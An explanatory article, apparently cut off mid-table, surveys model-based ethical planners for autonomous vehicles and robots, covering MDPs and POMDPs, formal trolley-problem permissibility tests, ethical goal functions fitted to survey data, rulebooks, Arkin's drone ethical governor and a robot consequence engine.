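# Model-based ethical planning in autonomous systems and its inefficiency on large unstructured sensor data

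## What a model-based ethical planner is and what is held against it

A model-based ethical planner is a computer system that chooses actions by reasoning over an explicit model of the world and explicitly stated ethical principles. "Explicit" means that people can read the model, change it and check the effect. Researchers have designed such planners for home robots, unmanned aircraft and driverless vehicles. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) defines the wider field, machine ethics, as the study of how autonomous systems can achieve ethical behaviour.

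Critics often describe these planners as inefficient, especially when they have to start from the raw output of cameras and laser scanners. This sensor data is unstructured, meaning that it is only a grid of brightness values or a set of distance measurements, with nothing to mark where a pedestrian ends and a wall begins.

### A van at a crossing

Suppose a small delivery vehicle is nearing a pedestrian crossing, and a parked van hides part of the crossing. Someone may be standing behind the van. The vehicle has three options, and their numbers are invented for illustration.

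| Action | Chance of a collision | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.01 | none |
| Slow down | 0.001 | 4 seconds |
| Stop | 0 | 15 seconds |

The first 4 seconds of delay remove nine tenths of the risk, and another 11 seconds remove the last thousandth. Whether that last reduction justifies waiting 11 more seconds is an ethical question that can't be answered from sensor data.

Engineers are also working on this situation. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) combined a planner that slows the car beside hidden areas with an emergency brake for the rare case in which a pedestrian appears too late, and tested the design in scenes with and without anyone crossing. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) were still looking for a way to guarantee that a car avoids hidden road users without making it drive more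 cautiously than necessary.

### From sensor to action

One colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels from the vehicle's camera holds about 6.2 million numbers. A perception component has to derive statements such as "the crossing is occupied" from these numbers. A fact is a statement about the situation that the planner can use. A state is one assignment of values to all the facts in the model, for example van parked, crossing occupied and vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour.

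The world model predicts what will happen next from a given state. In the example it supplies the collision chances and the delays. The ethical principle then bears on those predictions. It might rule out every action whose collision chance exceeds some limit, or it might fix how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. The planner runs the available actions through the world model, applies the principle and selects one, which the vehicle's controls carry out. Then the sensors deliver a new scene and the cycle starts again. (Designers disagree about where the principle should sit, and some put it behind the planner as a separate check.)

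The planner can produce either a plan or a policy. A plan is a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal, such as slowing down, passing a van, speeding up and delivering a parcel. This plan fails if a child steps into the road. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including the one in which the child steps out. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, work with policies because a fixed sequence may only rarely run as expected in an uncertain world.

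A model-based ethical planner looks several steps ahead, which most systems in machine ethics do not do, according to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira et al., 2025). In the paper's test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his next delivery is two hours away. He can wait, or take his neighbour Carla's supply without permission. Each hour of waiting carries a 0.6 chance of death. A planner that looks only one hour ahead would put his chance of surviving the wait at 0.4, but over the full two hours it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Taking the insulin gives him a 0.75 chance of survival, but it is theft and carries a 0.25 chance that Carla dies.

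Kolker and colleagues build their planner on a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model for such problems. An MDP has four parts:

- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before, which *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) credits with making otherwise intractable calculations feasible. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The value V of a state under the best policy satisfies

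V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In words, a state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted worth of the states to which that action may lead.

An MDP allows any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but it assumes that the agent knows the present state exactly. Kaelbling and colleagues describe such an agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". A vehicle lacks these abilities when a parked van blocks its view. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops the assumption of perfect perception. It adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state, and the system keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in.

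Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell from the west holds the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of 0.333 for each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it does not find the goal, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 from west to east. After a second try without the goal, the easternmost cell has a probability of 0.736. Not seeing the goal is evidence of where the robot is. In the same way, every moment in which nobody steps out from behind the van at the crossing changes the odds that somebody is there. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models almost exactly this scene as a POMDP. The pedestrian's existence is a hidden variable with the value 0 or 1. The pedestrian's position, speed, acceleration and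 habits are also hidden, including how close a car may come before the person starts to walk.

Even a POMDP of this kind takes processed observations as input rather than raw camera images. The corridor robot receives observations from a short list, so its designers can write a table of how often a corridor looks like a corner, but no one could write such a table for every possible image of a street.

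### Behaving well and representing ethics

A vehicle can behave well at a crossing without reasoning about ethics. Engineers considered pedestrians when they designed emergency braking, but the device just brakes when an obstacle is too close. The field still describes this difference in terms introduced by the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) defines ethical impact agents as machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents interpret general principles to fit the situation and can work out a reasonable answer when those principles conflict. Full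 ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor recommends that designers aim for the explicit kind, which acts from ethics and not merely according to it. In practice, if residents complain that delivery vehicles take the crossing too fast, the engineers of an implicit design have to work out which of many thresholds causes the behaviour. The engineers of an explicit design write down the acceptable risk in one place, so residents can dispute the number.

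Moor's category is wider than the model-based ethical planner. He allows that a machine might acquire its ethics through conventional programming, neural network training or simulated evolution. A trained network could then count as explicit without containing principles that anyone could read. *ApplE* (2025) applies the term more narrowly, to a system built on a written ontology, a structured vocabulary of ethical theories, agents and events. That usage fits the planners described here.

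How to build ethics into the machine is a separate design choice. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sorts the strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) explains that in a top-down design, an ethical theory such as utilitarianism or the golden rule defines how the system evaluates an action. In a bottom-up design, the system learns or evolves its behaviour from experience and discovers the moral standard along the way.

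Wallach saw problems with both top-down and bottom-up approaches. Top-down designers have to weigh values against each other, resolve conflicts between rules, calculate consequences and get adequate information to the system. Bottom-up methods seemed slow to him, and it was unclear what goal an evolving machine should have. Speed has since become less of an obstacle. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a bottom-up system that learned from 1.7 million human annotations and predicts moral judgements more accurately than standard language models.

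*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports that critics find top-down systems too rigid for unforeseen cases and bottom-up systems unable to give transparent reasons for their decisions. Some of that opacity comes from the designers rather than the networks. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and found that most of the papers never state their ethical specification, so the reviewers had to infer it.

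A model-based ethical planner takes a top-down approach to ethics, but it can use learned components for other tasks. The argument over its efficiency is largely about which tasks those are.

### The charge of inefficiency

Gros, Kester, Martens and Werkhoven (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, support explicit models but criticise them as inefficient on large unstructured sensor data. They want a vehicle to have an explicit world model and a separate ethical goal function, which is a formula that scores outcomes or actions by how far they respect stated values. Developers would be responsible for the vehicle's technical skill and regulators for its ethical compliance. They see the benefit as meaningful human control, meaning that people can understand and influence the system's decisions and take responsibility for them.

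The article concedes in its abstract that model-based approaches suffer from "inefficiencies in handling large amounts of unstructured data for low-level tasks" and in maintaining explicit knowledge bases. Low-level tasks are the early stages of perception, such as classifying an image. The article's conclusion omits the restriction to low-level tasks and refers only to inefficiency with substantial amounts of unstructured data.

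The body of the article argues that deep learning classifies images better because it picks up nuances and variations that hand-built models miss. It also argues that experts have to write the rules by hand, which is expensive and error-prone, and that maintaining any rule base requires complex verification. It warns that combinatorial explosions limit how many axioms a system can hold and how deeply it can reason. To address these problems, Gros and colleagues propose a hybrid system in which learned components read the sensors.

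Gros and colleagues cite other work for all of these claims and measure none of them. For the knowledge problem, they cite a 1988 article by Cullen and Bryman, from the era of expert systems. Cullen and Bryman were already asking in their subtitle whether the bottleneck was due for reassessment. The argument about images concerns accuracy, such as a classifier mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post, so "inefficient" is an odd word for the problem. Gros and colleagues also report that a motion planner built by Van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023) around a knowledge graph, a network of explicitly recorded objects and relations, was fast enough for real-time use in 309 simulated variations of four traffic situations. That result points against inefficiency, but a simulator can give a planner objects that are already labelled, so it may not show how much computation it takes to interpret real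 images.

Inefficiency is also relative to an alternative, and learned models need a lot of data and computation too. Gros and colleagues use GAIA-1, a learned world model from the driving company Wayve, as their contrast. Training it took 4,700 hours of recorded driving and 15 days on 64 graphics processors, or about 23,000 processor-hours.

### Three costs under one word

"Inefficient" can refer to at least three different expenses, and they fall on different people at different times.

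Reading the sensors means turning millions of numbers into a few facts, many times a second. This is the only one of the three that grows directly with the volume of raw data. Doubling a camera's resolution in each direction gives perception four times as many pixels to process, while the planner may still receive the same single fact about the crossing.

Writing and maintaining the knowledge takes human labour, mostly before the vehicle first drives. Someone has to record that parked vans can hide people, and perhaps that an ice-cream van makes a hidden child more likely. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out that designers of rule-based systems must decide in advance which rules to include, so situations they failed to anticipate cause trouble. The same survey describes HERA, a project that writes ethical principles as logical formulae. A human must build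 HERA's causal models beforehand, and HERA cannot revise them when circumstances change. Even a perfect camera would not supply common-sense knowledge, and Moor thought computers' lack of it was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics.

Searching for a plan takes computing time, either at each decision or in advance if the designers compute a whole policy before the vehicle sets out. This time depends far more on the number of facts than on the number of pixels. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 20 such facts give more than a million.

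These problems affect one another. When the perception system cannot determine whether anyone is behind the van, the designers need a POMDP instead of an MDP, so the planner has to search over probabilities of states rather than the states themselves. Designers can speed up the search by leaving facts out of the model, but if they leave out the van, nothing in the model will make the planner slow down.

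## Writing an ethical principle in a form a planner can use

A planner needs an ethical principle that it can evaluate from the predicted results of its actions. It cannot apply an instruction such as "take care near crossings". Designers mostly write the principle as a test, a score or a ranking. A test classifies plans as permissible or impermissible. A score assigns each outcome a number, and the planner looks for the best number. A ranking orders rules by importance, so that the planner follows the more important rule when two conflict.

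The form of the principle can change what the delivery vehicle does at the crossing. If the designers write a test that forbids any collision chance above 0.005, the vehicle may either slow down or stop. If they write a score instead, they have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a collision. At 10,000 seconds, keeping speed scores 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, slowing down scores 0.001 × 10,000 + 4 = 14 and stopping scores 15, so the vehicle slows down because that has the lowest score. If they rank avoiding collisions above avoiding delay, the vehicle stops, because stopping carries no collision risk and delay only counts between equally safe actions.

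### Six principles as yes-or-no tests

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) turned six principles from moral philosophy into tests that a program can run on a finished plan. Such tests are attractive because they give a definite verdict and a reason for it, which may be all an inspector wants to know.

Their model contains facts, actions and events that happen by themselves at set times, such as a trolley rolling forward. The designers also supply a utility function u, which assigns a number to every action and fact. The number is negative if the action or fact is morally bad, zero if it is indifferent and positive if it is good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. Actions have their own values, so designers can mark an action as bad even if all its effects are good.

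The six tests are:

- Deontology permits a plan if u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in it, whatever the consequences.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable state has a higher value than the plan's final state.
- Do-no-harm permits a plan if every bad fact in the final state would still be true after skipping any selection of the plan's actions.
- The Asimovian principle, which comes from the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, permits a plan if, for every bad fact in the final state, no alternative plan would have avoided that fact.
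- Do-no-instrumental-harm permits a plan if no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if the plan reaches the goal, but would miss it once the fact is deleted from the effects of some of the actions.
- Double effect permits a plan that meets five conditions. The plan passes the deontological test, at least one goal fact is good, no goal fact is bad, the plan passes do-no-instrumental-harm, and the final state has a value above zero.

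### The lever and the footbridge

Lindner and colleagues tried the tests on two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a big man off a footbridge into its path. The bystander's goal in both is to save the five.

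The survival of the five people has a value of 5, and their deaths have a value of −5. For the one man, the values are 1 and −1. Pulling the lever leads to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4. The totals are the same in the footbridge case. The act of pulling the lever has a value of 0, but the act of pushing the man has a value of −1, because Lindner and colleagues assume that pushing him is bad in itself.

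| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing (lever) | Push the man | Do nothing (footbridge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Utilitarianism | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
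| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Doing nothing does not achieve the bystander's goal of saving the five, so strictly it is not a plan for that goal. Lindner and colleagues judge it anyway under utilitarianism, do-no-harm and the Asimovian principle, and the verdicts under the other principles follow from their definitions.

Many people think that pulling the lever is acceptable and pushing the man is not. Utilitarianism cannot reproduce that difference because the totals are the same in both cases. Deontology reproduces it only because the designers gave pushing a value of −1. If they had entered 0, pushing would have passed the test.

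Do-no-instrumental-harm distinguishes the two cases by their causal structure instead. If we delete the man's death on the track from the effects of pushing him, he is still on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means to the goal. In the lever case, the death of the one is a side effect, because the trolley has already turned away from the five and they survive even if we delete his death.

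The last row of the table shows that, in the footbridge case, double effect forbids pushing and also forbids standing still, because the final state is worth −4 and the fifth condition requires a value above zero. This is surprising because the traditional doctrine is about when someone may carry out a harmful act, so it would hardly condemn a bystander who does not push. The verdict seems to come from the formalisation, which scores the final state regardless of who or what caused it.

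### Judging the plan as a whole

A planner that tested each action separately would misjudge some of them. For example, a home robot may have to wake a patient, which is bad, to give a medicine on time. A utilitarian test applied only to waking the patient would reject it, although the best final state depends on it.

Harm can also come from a combination of actions. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the logic with a room lit by both an electric light and a candle. The room stays bright if either one is removed, so a check that removes one at a time would imply that neither lights the room. Similarly, if a robot opens two gas taps and either would fill the kitchen with gas, skipping one of these actions doesn't prevent the harm. Skipping both does, which shows that the robot caused it. The do-no-harm test therefore considers every selection of actions. A plan of 10 actions has 1,024 selections,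 so the check takes a lot of computation for long plans.

The same test catches a robot that heals an injury and then inflicts it again. The person ends up no worse off than at the start, but skipping the second action would have left them healthy. The test misses a robot that injures someone who recovers before the plan ends, because it only covers bad facts in the final state. To rule out such plans, designers have to add a fact such as "someone has been hurt", which stays true once it becomes true.

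### When every plan fails

The Asimovian principle forbids all four options in the table because, whatever the bystander does, someone dies whom another plan would have saved. That may describe a dilemma accurately, but a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will do something even if it has no permissible plan.

One reply is to choose a principle that always permits at least one plan. Do-no-harm always permits doing nothing, because an empty plan has no actions that could be skipped to avoid harm. But if a vehicle's designers model its forward motion as an event that happens by itself, like the rolling of the trolley, then doing nothing means driving on. Do-no-harm would then permit the vehicle to hit a pedestrian it could have braked for. The designers can avoid this by treating driving on as an action, so that skipping it brings the vehicle to a halt.

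Another reply is to compare the plans that fail. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2016 proposal by Dennis and colleagues to order plans by their worst violations. The planner can then pick the least bad plan, but it no longer applies a yes-or-no test.

### Scores and augmented utilitarianism

If a planner scores a finite list of options, at least one always ranks best. Scores can also reflect how severe a harm is, so a broken arm can count for less than a death and more than a bruise.

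The ethical goal function that Gros, Kester, Martens and Werkhoven want for automated vehicles is a score of this kind. They base it on augmented utilitarianism, a framework by Aliman and Kester. Unlike classical utilitarianism, which evaluates only consequences, this framework also counts features of the action and of the agent. *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) connects this choice to dyadic morality, a psychological theory that people perceive harm when a thinking agent damages a vulnerable patient. A score can therefore include whether the car broke the law and whether the injured person had caused the danger, as well as how badly that person was hurt.

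The framework is descriptive, which means that it models the moral judgements people make without declaring which of them are correct. In *Moral Programming*, Aliman and Kester argue that human morality shifts with context and language, so machines need models of it that people can update. The simplest ethical goal function is a weighted sum:

U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world, Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state (for example, "severe injury" for physical harm), uᵢ turns that level into a number, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The formula is easy to compute, and anyone can see which attribute decided a case. Finding the attributes and weights is the hard part.

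Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues would leave the choice of attributes to legislators, who would act on evidence from "experiencers", people appointed to represent society's values. For their study, 100 people recruited on a university campus took this role, 73 of them aged 18 to 24. The researchers took a first list of attributes from biomedical ethics. They reasoned that a doctor with too little medicine faces a similar choice to a car that must hit someone. Participants then read pairs of traffic scenes, one life-threatening and one not. In one scene, an empty car with failed brakes approaches two pedestrians, a cashier and a lawyer. Participants rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5 and could add their own attributes.

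Physical harm had the highest average in life-threatening scenes, at 4.61. Social status, which covered traits such as profession and gender, had the lowest, at 1.86. The legality of the car's action scored 2.42 in life-threatening scenes and 3.07 in the others, while protecting the car scored 2.01 and 3.80. The researchers added environmental harm and energy efficiency to the list based on participants' suggestions.

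A high rating shows that an attribute matters, but not how much of it people would give up for something else, so the researchers had to make people choose.

### The Dutch choice experiment

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people at a Dutch university to choose between outcomes of an unavoidable dilemma, and removed two who failed attention checks. Of the sample, 78 per cent were students and 80 per cent were between 18 and 24.

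Each participant read 24 of 30 text scenarios. Each scenario offered two actions by the car and the option of choosing neither. The actions differed in six attributes with four levels each. Every outcome involved severe injury or death in the 12 "critical" scenarios, and at most minor injury in the 18 "non-critical" ones. The researchers kept the two types of scenario separate because they expected participants to avoid severe harm regardless of the other attributes, which would have hidden the effect of those attributes.

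They then fitted a multinomial logit model, which assumes that the probability of choosing an option grows with its utility:

P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(neither))

A utility advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The model assigns a number to each level, so that number already combines the w and u of the weighted sum. The table lists the estimates in the order of the levels.

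| Attribute | Levels | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | none; minor; severe; fatal | –; –; 0.45; −0.70 | 1.09; −0.03; –; – |
| Psychological harm | none; low; moderate; severe trauma | –; –; −0.99; −1.54 | 0.02; −0.19; −0.53; −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility for the danger | full; partial; none; pushed by outside factors | 0; −1.40; −1.89; −1.47 | −0.23; −0.34; −0.72; −0.91 |
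| Victim's age ("fair innings") | 80 or over; 50–70; 20–49; child | 0; −0.33; −1.77; −1.30 | −0.48; −0.29; −0.63; −0.80 |
| Legality of the car's action | legal; minor; moderate; severe violation | 0; −1.71; −1.24; −1.87 | 0.02; −0.58; −0.65; −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | minimal; low; moderate; high | 0; 0.49; −0.41; −0.60 | −0.34; −0.32; −0.54; −1.00 |

The complete goal function has two stages. If one option involves minor harm or none and the other involves severe injury or death, the car takes the less harmful option. If both options fall into the same group, it adds up the weights for that group and takes the option with the higher total. The first stage is an assumption based on a pilot study, since participants in the main experiment never had to choose between the groups.

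In cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting, the model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers also report a goodness of fit (McFadden's rho-squared) of 0.43 and 0.46 for the two groups, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing among all three options. These values make the fit look better than it is, because participants chose neither action only 3.4 per cent of the time, and a model using only that fact would reach about 0.25.

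Part of the problem is that the participants disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29, while the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions is 0.67. Gros and colleagues answer that people hold different moral values for legitimate reasons and that democracies work despite this. That is fair, but the disagreement means the weights describe an average that many participants would reject in a particular case.

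A text questionnaire may also produce different weights than a simulator would. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), the dissertation that brings this research together, compared text, images and 3D video and found that more immersive formats lead people to pay more attention to outcomes.

### A bus lane and a life

The estimated weights can produce an alarming decision. Suppose a car has two options that are otherwise alike. It can obey every traffic law and kill a pedestrian, or it can briefly enter a bus lane, which is the study's own example of a minor infraction, and leave the pedestrian severely injured. The lawful option scores −0.70 + 0 = −0.70 and the unlawful one scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, so the formula selects the option that kills the pedestrian.

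The first stage of the goal function does not prevent this, because severe injury and death both count as high harm. The gap between them is 1.15, which is smaller than the penalty for a minor infraction.

The participants probably did not want this. When asked directly, all of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, and only 13 per cent said the same of legality. Legality also scored low in life-threatening scenes in the earlier rating study. Imprecise weights are a better explanation. A minor infraction has a larger penalty than a moderate one, which makes little sense, and the standard error of the minor-infraction penalty is 0.38, while the margin in the bus-lane example is only 0.56. Many of the estimates were also strongly correlated, so their effects were hard to separate. The researchers later removed or merged some levels, including the moderate infraction, and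 the 63.8 per cent figure comes from that reduced model.

Gros and colleagues present the function as a first step and plan to correct it through what they call a socio-technological feedback loop. They would show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, ask whether the decisions are acceptable, and revise the weights or add interactions between attributes. Regulators would check the rules, and experience on the road would lead to further changes. Other countries could repeat the experiment to derive their own weights.

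With an explicit function, a reader who has the table can find the bus-lane error by subtraction. Correcting the error is harder. Better data might shrink the penalty for the infraction, but any finite penalty can still outweigh a small enough difference in harm, and several minor penalties can add up to more than the penalty for a death. The designers could fix the example by putting death in a group of its own, above severe injury, which would replace part of the score with a ranking.

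### Rulebooks

To rank lives against traffic offences, designers only have to agree on which matters more, without deciding how many offences would equal a life. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a ranking system of this kind for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that measures how badly an outcome x violates some requirement, with r(x) = 0 for full compliance. The outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

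For example, a car may be moving too fast to stop for an obstacle in its lane. It can stay in the lane and hit the obstacle, or avoid it by crossing a double solid line.

| Rule, in order of priority | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | violated | satisfied |
| Do not cross a double line | satisfied | violated |

Crossing the double line does worse on the lower-ranked line rule but better on the higher-ranked collision rule, so the car crosses. Without an obstacle, both options would satisfy the collision rule, and the line rule would decide. With this ranking, nobody has to list the exceptions to the line rule. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) supports a similar order for everyday driving. Its case study of cars overtaking cyclists found a consistent priority for safety and some flexibility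 about traffic law.

The order of the rules can also encode contested judgements. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. Under the second rulebook, the car has a faster collision to avoid being at fault, and people could reasonably object to that.

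Rulebooks also cover cases where every plan fails. Censi and colleagues never treat a planning problem as infeasible, on the grounds that a car must choose the least catastrophic option even when all of them are terrible. They therefore advise against rules that only record whether a violation occurred. A speed rule should measure how long the car is above the limit. A rule against hitting people should measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

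Designers may also leave two rules unranked, such as staying in the lane and keeping a distance from parked cars. Some outcomes then can't be ranked against each other, and each manufacturer can choose between them. Censi and colleagues want national regulations to set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. The company's researchers estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

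In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested how well such an order matches human judgement. Their 19 driving rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sorted the rules into seven groups for people to rank. Five of the groups applied to an existing set of 92 driving scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. The rulebook matched 80.9 per cent of the human preferences without being trained on them. The typical person agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room to do better. Most of these judgements were about ordinary driving and are probably easier to predict than judgements about the Dutch dilemmas.

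### When the top rule decides everything

A strict ranking has the opposite weakness to a score, because the smallest improvement on the top rule outweighs any loss on all the others. This caused a problem in ScenicRules when several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default rulebook ranked keeping a distance above behaving predictably, so it favoured swerves and lane changes. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had come too close to it. Chang and colleagues reversed the two priorities for that scene. When they adjusted the order separately for each scenario, with safety-critical rules still at the top, agreement rose to about 86 per cent. But someone then has to decide which order applies where. For instance, an ambulance on duty may need to rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road.

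Uncertainty makes the problem worse because almost any two actions differ slightly in their chance of a collision, so the lower rules may never affect the choice. The delivery vehicle would stop for 15 seconds at every partly hidden crossing. If staying in the depot were an option, the planner would choose that instead, because it is safer still.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, answers this objection with a threshold for each rule. The violation of a rule becomes

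max{ρ(r) − γ, 0}

where ρ(r) is the risk of violating rule r and γ is the largest acceptable risk. All actions at or below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, and the next rule decides between them. If the vehicle's collision threshold is 0.001, slowing down and stopping both comply, and the delay rule selects slowing down. If no action can meet the threshold, the planner chooses the one that exceeds it least. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), Wongpiromsarn applies the method to a simulated car merging on to a highway, where avoiding a collision ranks above keeping a three-second gap.

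The designers can choose a different measure of risk for each rule. They can use the average, but it can make a rare disaster look negligible. Conditional value at risk averages only the worst cases. If slowing down leads to a collision once in 1,000 crossings, the rate is one in ten among the worst 1 per cent. The calculation can also include people's reactions to the vehicle. Wongpiromsarn notes that a car slowing down near a crossing may encourage a pedestrian to step out, so the chance of a collision depends partly on the car's action.

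Thresholds bring back some of the trade-off that a ranking was supposed to avoid. With a collision risk limit of 0.001, the delivery vehicle slows down, but with a limit of 0.0009 it stops and waits another 11 seconds. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether the lower risk justifies the wait. Once the risk is below the limit, the collision rule gives the vehicle no reason to reduce it further, even when doing so has no drawback. A designer could add a second collision rule, without a threshold, at the bottom of the ranking so that the vehicle takes the safer of two otherwise equal actions.

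## Checking proposed actions from outside the planner

Designers can build an ethical principle into the planner or, more simply, use a separate component to check the actions it proposes. This component, called an ethical governor, permits, forbids or replaces each action before it reaches the motors, so the planner itself can be an ordinary one built only to get the task done. At the crossing, if the planner proposes keeping speed because that is fastest, a governor that applies the 0.005 limit on collision risk makes the vehicle slow down instead.

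### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an ethical governor for armed drones and tested a prototype in simulation. The governor had to stop a drone from firing whenever the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement forbade it. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which kept the machine within safe bounds.

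The drone's perception system first classifies each possible target, for example as a combatant or a non-combatant, and attaches a measure of certainty, which must exceed a threshold set before the mission. Each time the drone proposes an action, the governor again derives logical statements from the perception data, the proposed action and mission data such as maps. These statements might say that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a cultural landmark.

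The governor keeps its constraints in two databases, one for the laws of war and one for the rules of the current mission. Each constraint has a description for people to read and a logical form for the program to evaluate. The ban on attacking cultural property, for instance, applies if the drone has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The governor then works through the constraints in a fixed order:

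1. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the shot.
2. If no prohibition applies, it looks for an obligation to fire, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.
3. If there is an obligation, it takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would do the least collateral damage without breaking a prohibition. If the damage is still too high for the target's military importance, it tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the shot.

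After blocking a shot, the governor reports the responsible constraint to the planner and the operator so that they can replan. In the prototype, the drone just continued its mission.

In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and proposed an attack, which the governor blocked because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack. That permission depended on the most contestable judgement in the system, an entry in a table of invented values that allowed a low level of collateral damage for a target of that importance.

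Arkin's group described accurate target recognition as a major assumption of its work. If the perception system labels a civilian as a combatant with high certainty, the civilian can be killed even when every later step works as designed.

The design also relies on a safe default. A drone can hold its fire and fly on, but a moving vehicle has no safe default, since braking hard can also injure someone. Arkin nevertheless told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the architecture should also work for service robots. His group was already using a version in health care.

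### The consequence engine

A list of prohibitions only covers situations that someone anticipated. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, had their robot predict the results of its actions instead. A simulator called the consequence engine makes these predictions. It runs alongside the robot's normal controller, and the robot still works without it.

The engine starts from the current positions of the robot and everyone nearby. For each of the robot's possible next actions, it simulates what would happen to each agent and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). After scoring all the actions, it passes the results to the controller, which acts on them. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scores with a person walking towards a hole in the ground.

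| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | human falls into the hole |

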